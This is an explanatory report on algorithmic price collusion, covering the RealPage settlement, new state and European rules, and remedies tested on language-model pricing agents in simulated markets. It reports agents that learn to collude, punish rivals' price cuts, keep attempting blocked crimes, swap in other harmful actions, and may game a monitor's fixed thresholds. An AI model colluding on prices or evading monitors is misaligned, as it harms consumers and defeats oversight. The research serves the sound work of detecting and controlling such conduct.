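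### How the RealPage case ended

The US government's case against RealPage, whose rent-setting software Calder-Wang and Kim studied, ended in a settlement. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes three claims: that landlords and RealPage agreed to share sensitive data, that they agreed to use software that aligned their pricing, and that RealPage used its store of data to monopolise the market for such software. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had broken the law.

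The settlement sets different rules for using the software and for training its models. When the software recommends a rent, it can use public information and the landlord's own records, but not rivals' private data. RealPage can still train its models on private data from many landlords if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Existing models can't estimate separate effects for any area smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data can't do so for any area smaller than the whole country.

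RealPage also has to change features that the government said pushed rents up. The old software had "guardrails" that could override the model's recommendation. Suppose a program lets rents rise by up to 5% at a time but fall by only 2%. If the model recommends a 5% rise and then a 5% fall, a rent of $2,000 goes up to $2,100 but comes back down only to $2,058. These limits must now be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own. Landlords must also be free to reject recommendations, and must choose their own settings for accepting them automatically.

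The company can no longer survey landlords for private information or discuss pricing strategies at its user meetings. An independent monitor will check its compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

A less noticed term of the RealPage settlement covers landlords who get the same advice without sharing any data. A new building has no rental history, so RealPage used to substitute another building's records or an artificial demand curve. If two rival buildings used the same substitute, their recommended rents would tend to move together. The settlement prohibits using the same substitute for competing properties with different owners.

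The settlement still allows competing landlords to use one model trained on their pooled historical data. Calder-Wang and Kim had raised the possibility that the program underestimates how many tenants leave when rents rise. If old data led to this error, the program would make it for every landlord at once. Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that a group favouring stronger enforcement criticised the deal, but that the government told the court the deal fully resolved the problem.

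North Carolina's separate case was continuing when the judge approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. Landlords have also settled. Greystar, one of the largest in the country, agreed to pay several states $7 million, and LivCor agreed to pay nine states the same amount, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

### New state laws

California and New York have written rules specifically for shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence a price. The law makes it illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends.

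The ban on conspiracies adds little, since conspiracies were already illegal, but the ban on coercion goes further because a vendor could break it without any agreement between its customers. Courts will have to decide whether coercion includes milder pressure, such as scoring hotels on how often they override the software.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it does not need to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This could help plaintiffs whose evidence fits both an agreement and conscious parallelism, at least until they have seen the defendants' documents.

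New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes but is stricter. It applies to software that collects prices, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such advice breaks the law, and the state does not have to prove that the landlords agreed with each other. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech because it bans even advice based on public information. Connecticut passed a narrower law targeting rental software that uses competitors' non-public data.

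None of these laws covers two firms whose separate agents learn to keep prices high. California's law concerns common algorithms, and these firms would not have one. The New York and Connecticut laws concern software that draws on several landlords' information.

### Europe and Britain

European Union law also starts from contact between firms, but it covers slightly more than agreements. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. The EU's top court applied this to software in the *Eturas* case of 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part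 in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that a firm can't escape liability by blaming its algorithm, because it controls the algorithm much as it controls its employees. But EU law lets firms adapt intelligently to what they see their rivals doing, so two independently chosen pricing agents that only watch each other's public prices would probably be lawful.

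Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The conditions that EU courts apply to collective dominance resemble the economics of tacit collusion: each firm can see what the others do, a firm that deviates faces retaliation, and outsiders can't disrupt the arrangement. Dominance itself isn't illegal, so an authority would also have to show an abuse, such as unfairly high prices, and prove what a fair price was. The Commission's September 2026 guidelines on Article 102 concern exclusionary abuses, in which dominant firms shut out rivals. Agents that only overcharge customers don't shut out rivals, and their high prices may even attract new ones.

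British law has a similar ban on agreements and concerted practices. In March 2026, the CMA described four routes to collusion. The ban most clearly covers the route in which sellers agree on prices and then use software. It can also cover sellers who knowingly pass confidential data through a common supplier. It is much harder to apply to the other two routes, in which firms separately adopt software that follows rivals' prices or agents learn by themselves to charge high prices.

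The CMA can also investigate a whole market and order changes if competition works badly there, without finding that anyone broke the law. American antitrust agencies largely lack this power. The CMA's predecessor used it in 2014 after concluding that British cement producers were coordinating. It made the largest producer sell a plant and restricted the publication of recent sales data, which had helped the firms monitor each other. Such an investigation could cover self-taught pricing agents, but it can take well over a year and does not compensate customers for the high prices they paid.

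### Should the law reach collusion without agreement?

Lawyers were arguing about tacit collusion long before software could learn it. In 1962 Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that sellers who take account of their rivals' reactions are behaving rationally, and that a court could hardly order them to stop because it would struggle to say what they should do instead. In 1969 the legal scholar Richard Posner replied that firms choose to collude tacitly and would do so less often if they faced penalties. Courts mostly followed Turner. Posner, by then a judge, accepted in a 2015 ruling on text-message prices that tacit collusion is lawful.

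An effects-based rule would instead hold firms responsible when their software keeps prices above the competitive level, whether or not anyone agreed. Its supporters can point out that customers pay the same price either way. Requiring an agreement also made more sense when competitors usually had to talk to collude. If programs can coordinate by observing prices, a firm could avoid liability by letting an agent set its prices and not checking how it does so. An effects-based rule would give the firm a reason to test the agent first.

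Software also weakens Turner's practical objection. A court cannot inspect a manager's thoughts or make the manager forget how rivals will react, but it could order a firm to change its pricing agent's instructions. Tran and Yu found that their GPT-5.2 agents stopped punishing price cuts when told that only the current period counted. However, requiring an instruction like that might also prevent a firm from offering low introductory prices to build a customer base.

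The first argument against an effects-based rule is that the competitive price is hard to determine. In a simulation, the researcher can calculate it from known costs and demand, but a court would have to estimate both, and a small error could make a careful seller liable. A hotel that doubles its rates during a large convention may only be rationing scarce rooms. If high prices were enough for liability, courts would in effect be regulating prices.

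Penalties could also discourage useful software, such as the repricing tools that at first made goods cheaper on Amazon. Even a test for punishment rather than high prices would make mistakes, because competing firms follow each other's price cuts too. Suppose 2% of 10,000 pricing programs collude, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 180 colluding programs and 490 innocent ones. A flag might therefore justify investigating a firm, but not fining it.

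Joseph Harrington, whose definition of collusion Calvano and colleagues use, has proposed a middle course in which the law would ban pricing programs with particular properties, such as a built-in scheme for punishing rivals' price cuts. Firms would know in advance what to avoid, and a seller could still charge a high price for scarce goods. But many agents in the experiments, such as Lee's Gemini sellers and Dou and colleagues' trading programs in noisy markets, earned high profits without punishing anyone. A ban on punishment would not cover those agents, and a rule broad enough to cover them would also cover firms that had simply misjudged their customers.

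The FTC can already act without proving an agreement, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition". It tried to use this power against four makers of petrol additives that had independently adopted practices that made it easier to keep prices high, such as announcing price rises well in advance. An appeals court rejected the case in 1984, holding that without an agreement, the FTC needed at least evidence of anticompetitive intent or of the absence of a legitimate business reason. The FTC might meet that standard against a firm that chose a pricing agent because tests showed it would punish rivals, but probably not against one that bought an agent to save staff time, even if both agents charged the same prices.

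## Remedies for agents, markets and institutions

Competition law can punish sellers who agree on prices, but it mostly doesn't cover agents that learn on their own to keep prices high. Researchers have therefore tried other remedies in simulated markets, such as warning an agent, fining it or bringing in another seller. Financial supervisors have a few tools in force for AI and are discussing several more.

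### Warnings, damages and a random rival

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model developed in China, in the two-firm logit market. The agents received either the profit wording or the volume wording from Fish and colleagues' experiment. Garra ran each combination of wording and remedy seven times, for 300 periods each time.

The simplest remedy was to warn agents in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The warning was the only change, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring it.

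Another remedy deducted expected damages from each firm's profit. In every period, a simulated regulator set a probability of detection, φ, based on how far the average price was above the competitive level. It also kept a running total, X, of each firm's overcharges. If a firm earned π, its agent saw a profit of

π − φX

The agents did not know the formula or that a regulator existed, and their plans gave no clear sign that they had worked it out. The design follows a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not. A fixed fine gives a cartel no reason to charge 1.60 instead of 1.90, because the fine is the same at both prices.

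Garra also added a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. Adding it lowers the competitive price for the other two sellers to about 1.38. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods.

| Remedy | Competitive price | Profit wording | Volume wording | Profit-wording runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
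| Expected damages | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random seller | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

Under the profit wording, the warning removed a little over half of the excess over the competitive price, and damages removed 86% of it. Profits also fell. Two firms that both charged 1.73 would earn 0.31 each, compared with 0.27 at 1.58 and 0.24 at 1.51, before any deduction. Without a remedy, agents given the profit wording earned significantly more than those given the volume wording, but the difference was not significant under any of the three remedies.

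Seven runs is a small sample. Under the volume wording, prices were already below the competitive level, so the remedies had nothing to correct. The warning seemed to raise those prices, but this was probably chance.

Damages would also be harder to apply outside a simulation. Garra's regulator knew the competitive price and adjusted profits every period, while a court would award damages years later. An agent that sees only its last 100 periods could not link such an award to the prices that led to it. The firm would have to estimate the expected damages and subtract them from the profits it shows its agent. To copy the random seller, a regulator would in effect have to become a seller in the market.

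### Fines under a public rulebook

The *Institutional AI* proposal argues that training and written instructions may fail once an agent can gain by ignoring them. It recommends changing the agent's environment instead, so that the agent gains most by complying.

The proposal centres on a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the evidence that moves it between them. In the companion *Institutional AI* experiment, a firm could be active, warned, fined or suspended. One program checked for signs of collusion after each round, another applied the listed penalty, and a log recorded every step. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and firms could earn credits towards lower fines by changing their behaviour.

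The market had two firms and two goods, and the firms chose quantities instead of prices. It was modelled on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model agents divided the goods between themselves. There, the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with a different good cheaper for each firm. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800.

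The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the competitive outcome. A complete division of the market scores 4. They ran each set of rules 90 times, using three models from different companies, both alone and in mixed pairs.

| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs scoring 4 | Average total profit |
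|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.0 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph with fines | 1.8 | 6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. The average score fell from 3.2 to 2.4 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with GPT-5 Mini. But Keppo and colleagues found that a plain instruction to avoid collusion had a large effect on prices, so whether a ban works may depend on the model or market.

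Fines can deter a firm that only wants profit if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the probability that the monitor detects collusion and S is the cost of the penalty. With the numbers above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. If the monitor detects this half the time, the penalty has to cost at least 711. The lowest fine, 35% of 1,800, is only 630, but the next one is 1,350. The threat alone was not enough in the experiment, where 81 of the 90 runs led to at least one warning or penalty.

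The scores may overstate the improvement, because the monitor checks the same features that determine the score. If the firms cut the total output of each good to 60 units but kept their competitive shares, each would make 38 units of the good it produces more cheaply and 22 of the other. The price would rise to 70 and each firm would earn about 10% more than under competition, yet the collusion score would be 0. The monitor also checks whether firms change their output in step, so it might still catch them. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, but fines account for part of that drop. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

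### Blocking actions between agents

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared penalties with prevention in a simulated town. Its ten agents all ran on xAI's Grok, which had produced a violent society in an earlier simulation. They could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings.

In 18 runs, a rule refused every criminal command before it took effect, so the agents could not commit any crimes. They kept trying, and the rule refused 341 attempts.

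Penalties worked less well. In one study, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere. A signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone, and there were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept committing crimes, typically one simulated hour after a penalty.

The rule for fines helps to explain this. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported only a third of crimes, so even if every report was proven, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the gain. Larger penalties might deter an agent that wants influence, but they might not deter Anchor, which was instructed in its profile to create conflict and to see being reported as more conflict.

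Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested what happens when the organisation that applies the rules cheats. They divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the town. The cheating host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against other agents. When every organisation checked each action for itself, the same cheating failed. A marketplace that also sells its own goods would have a similar conflict of interest. Two of the researchers designed the record-keeping system they tested, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published the data.

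Blocking works well for actions that a rule can define in advance, such as releasing a payment without approval or opening a private channel to a rival seller. It works less well for prices, because a seller may have a good reason to charge 1.80. Agents may also replace a blocked action with another one. In one run under a version of the rule that allowed a limited number of intimidations, the agents used them up and turned to punching.

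### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

A marketplace decides which offers shoppers see, so it can make undercutting more profitable. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using theory and simulations with Q-learning programs.

Suppose a marketplace in the logit example shows only the cheaper of two offers and chooses at random when they tie. Two colluding sellers then each get half of the sales, but one that cuts its price by a penny gets them all. If competition afterwards drives the price down to cost, the rule raises the minimum discount factor for collusion from 0.39 to 0.5, which patient sellers still meet easily. Shoppers can end up worse off, because the colluding sellers' most profitable price falls only from 1.925 to about 1.80, and losing the choice between two products outweighs the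 saving.

Johnson and colleagues therefore also considered rules that depend on past prices. For example, a seller that wins the display by cutting its price might keep it until a rival undercuts it by at least 0.30. The seller can then charge 1.30, because a rival would have to price at or below the cost of 1 to displace it. It earns 0.283 in every later period, slightly more than the 0.276 it would earn by colluding at 1.80. The seller loses nothing when competition returns, so the threat of competition cannot sustain collusion, even among very patient sellers. Shoppers are about as well off with one product at 1.30 as with two at the competitive price of 1.473.

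In their theoretical analysis, Johnson and colleagues found that steering demand can greatly help shoppers even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with Q-learners, the gains sometimes depended on rules that take past prices into account and treat sellers unequally. Language-model agents might respond differently.

A marketplace may also have little reason to adopt such a rule. If it takes a percentage of sales, its commission in this example would be 13% lower at a price of 1.30 than when both sellers collude at 1.925, unless the lower price brought in more shoppers.

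### Auditing a seller's own data

A regulator could instead test whether each seller's program has low regret, meaning it could not have earned much more by charging other prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed such a test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), using calibrated regret, which considers separately, for each price the program charged, how much more it could have earned by replacing that price with another.

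Suppose a seller meets one customer per round and pays £5 for each unit it sells. A simplified audit would work like this:

1. In each round, the program records the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and whether the customer bought. Over 1,000 rounds, it charges £10 with a probability of 90% and £8 with a probability of 10%.
2. The regulator estimates how often each price would have led to a sale. The program made 360 sales in 900 rounds at £10, or 40%, and 80 sales in 100 rounds at £8, or 80%. If the probabilities change from round to round, the regulator gives more weight to rounds in which the program drew an unlikely price. Otherwise, a program that charges more when demand is strong would distort the estimates.
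3. The regulator calculates the average profit per round, which is £2.00 at £10 and £2.40 at £8.
4. It then works out what the seller missed. Charging £8 in the 900 rounds at £10 would have earned 40p more in each, so the regret is 36p per round overall.
5. The seller passes if its regret is below a limit that allows for learning and sampling error.

A seller that passes the test has responded well to the prices it faced, given its costs. The regulator needs no evidence of messages or intentions and does not have to understand the program. The test can also catch agents that charge too much but do not punish rivals, which Harrington's proposed ban on punishment would miss. But the slow firm in Brown and MacKay's example would also fail, because it charges 1.5 when 1.125 would earn more at its rival's current price.

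High prices can pass if the seller exaggerates its costs. If the seller above claims that each unit costs £6, both prices appear to earn £1.60 and the regret disappears. In the logit market, two firms could charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and pass by claiming a cost of 1.53 instead of 1. The follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledges this weakness and suggests accepting only costs that are reasonable for the industry. Even if the regulator rejected costs overstated by more than 10%, firms could still charge about 1.56 instead of 1.47.

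The regulator also learns little about a market from a pass if it audits only one seller, because a rival can lead a low-regret program to high prices. The test needs enough data on prices the seller rarely charges. If the program had charged £8 only ten times, the typical sampling error in its estimated profit would be 38p, almost as large as the 40p difference the regulator wants to detect. The original test therefore requires programs to try every price occasionally. The follow-up drops this requirement by assuming the highest regret consistent with the data. The case for the audit rests on mathematical proofs, not on a trial with deployed pricing software.

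### What financial supervisors have in force

Supervisors worry more about many agents failing at once than about high prices. The table shows how far the Bank of England and its partners had progressed with each tool by early December 2026.

| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Principles for how banks manage the risks of their models, including AI | In force |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | In force since July 2026 |
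| Scenario analysis of shocks from AI | Under way |
| Simulations of herding by trading agents | Under way |
| Market-wide halts for faulty AI | Idea |
| Arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions | Idea |

Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for AI. Breeden (2026) agreed in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that stress testing was valuable. But the Bank planned to use its AI scenarios to inform its broader stress tests and did not commit to a separate AI test.

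A useful test for herding has to include how firms affect each other. Suppose ten funds would each sell £100 million of shares after a 5% fall, and each sale of that size lowers the price by another 1%. A supervisor who tests one fund at a time sees a further fall of 1%, but if all ten sell, the further fall is about 10%. Breeden says the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations could also test whether giving trading agents public policy objectives would help. Members of the Bank and FCA's AI Consortium, which brings together industry and public bodies, also preferred simulated exercises to forecasts of specific outcomes, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

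UK financial regulators began overseeing critical suppliers on 13 July 2026, starting with cloud and technology businesses owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to the list, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The European Union had named 19 critical technology suppliers a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

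None of the nine British suppliers is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although the Treasury could add one if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The regime covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to finance. It would apply if a cloud failure stopped ten banks from making payments, but it probably would not help if a model kept running and misjudged the same loans at all ten.

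The recovery plans are at an earlier stage. Breeden raised the possibility of systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022, or of completely separate backup systems for key firms. These ideas were mainly a response to cyberattacks, but a bank whose agents had gone wrong would also need a way to make essential payments without them. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described Breeden's speech as a possible shift towards rules specific to AI.

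### Why people cannot approve every action

The earlier example illustrates Breeden's doubt about involving a person in every action. The 20 agents made 2,400 decisions an hour and each reviewer could check 12, so approving every decision would take 200 reviewers and the agents would save little labour. Faster approval would remove the bottleneck, but also most of the scrutiny. In trading, prices can move before a person has read the approval request.

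Requiring human approval only for large actions does not control what many agents do together. Suppose banks let each customer's agent move up to £5,000 without approval. If 200,000 agents react to the same news, they can withdraw £1 billion without anyone reviewing a request. A supervisor would also need limits on total flows, or a way to stop many agents at once. One member of the AI Consortium suggested kill switches for agents that drive customers' behaviour.

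### What the remedies cost

Using several models reduces the risk that one error will spread everywhere, but the additional models may be worse or more expensive. Suppose an office's best model gets 3% of cases wrong and another gets 6% wrong. If the office divides its cases equally between them, no single flaw affects every claimant, but the average error rate rises to 4.5%. The office may do better to have the best model decide every case and the weaker one check its decisions. A second copy of the best model, used as the checker, might repeat 80% of the errors and catch 90% of the rest, leaving 2.5% of cases wrong. The weaker model might repeat only 40% of the errors and catch 70% of the rest, leaving 1.7% wrong. The office would still have to buy, test and update two models.

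Using a variety of models is less dependable as a remedy for collusion. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, pairs of different models had an average collusion score of 3.2 without rules, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model.

Publishing the data that regulators need to find collusion can also help sellers collude, because it lets them spot a rival's price cut. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, and the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that publication had probably helped the suppliers coordinate. A shared record that every competitor can read, like the one in the simulated town, may create the same problem. An audit like Hartline and colleagues' avoids it if only the regulator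 sees each seller's records.

Trading halts give people time to find a fault, but investors who need cash cannot sell during a halt. Depositors who promised to stay in Fu and colleagues' simulated banks similarly gave up the option to withdraw their money. A halt can also speed up selling if traders see it coming. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended it. AI agents that learn from experience might also learn to sell before a halt.

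A switch that stops only AI agents would create a different problem if those agents supplied most of the offers to buy. If they supplied 70%, switching them off would leave only 30% of the usual demand to absorb sales. Leaving them on also carries risks. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity. Short pauses like the one in the 2010 Flash Crash limit these risks, but a halt may also need to cover related markets.
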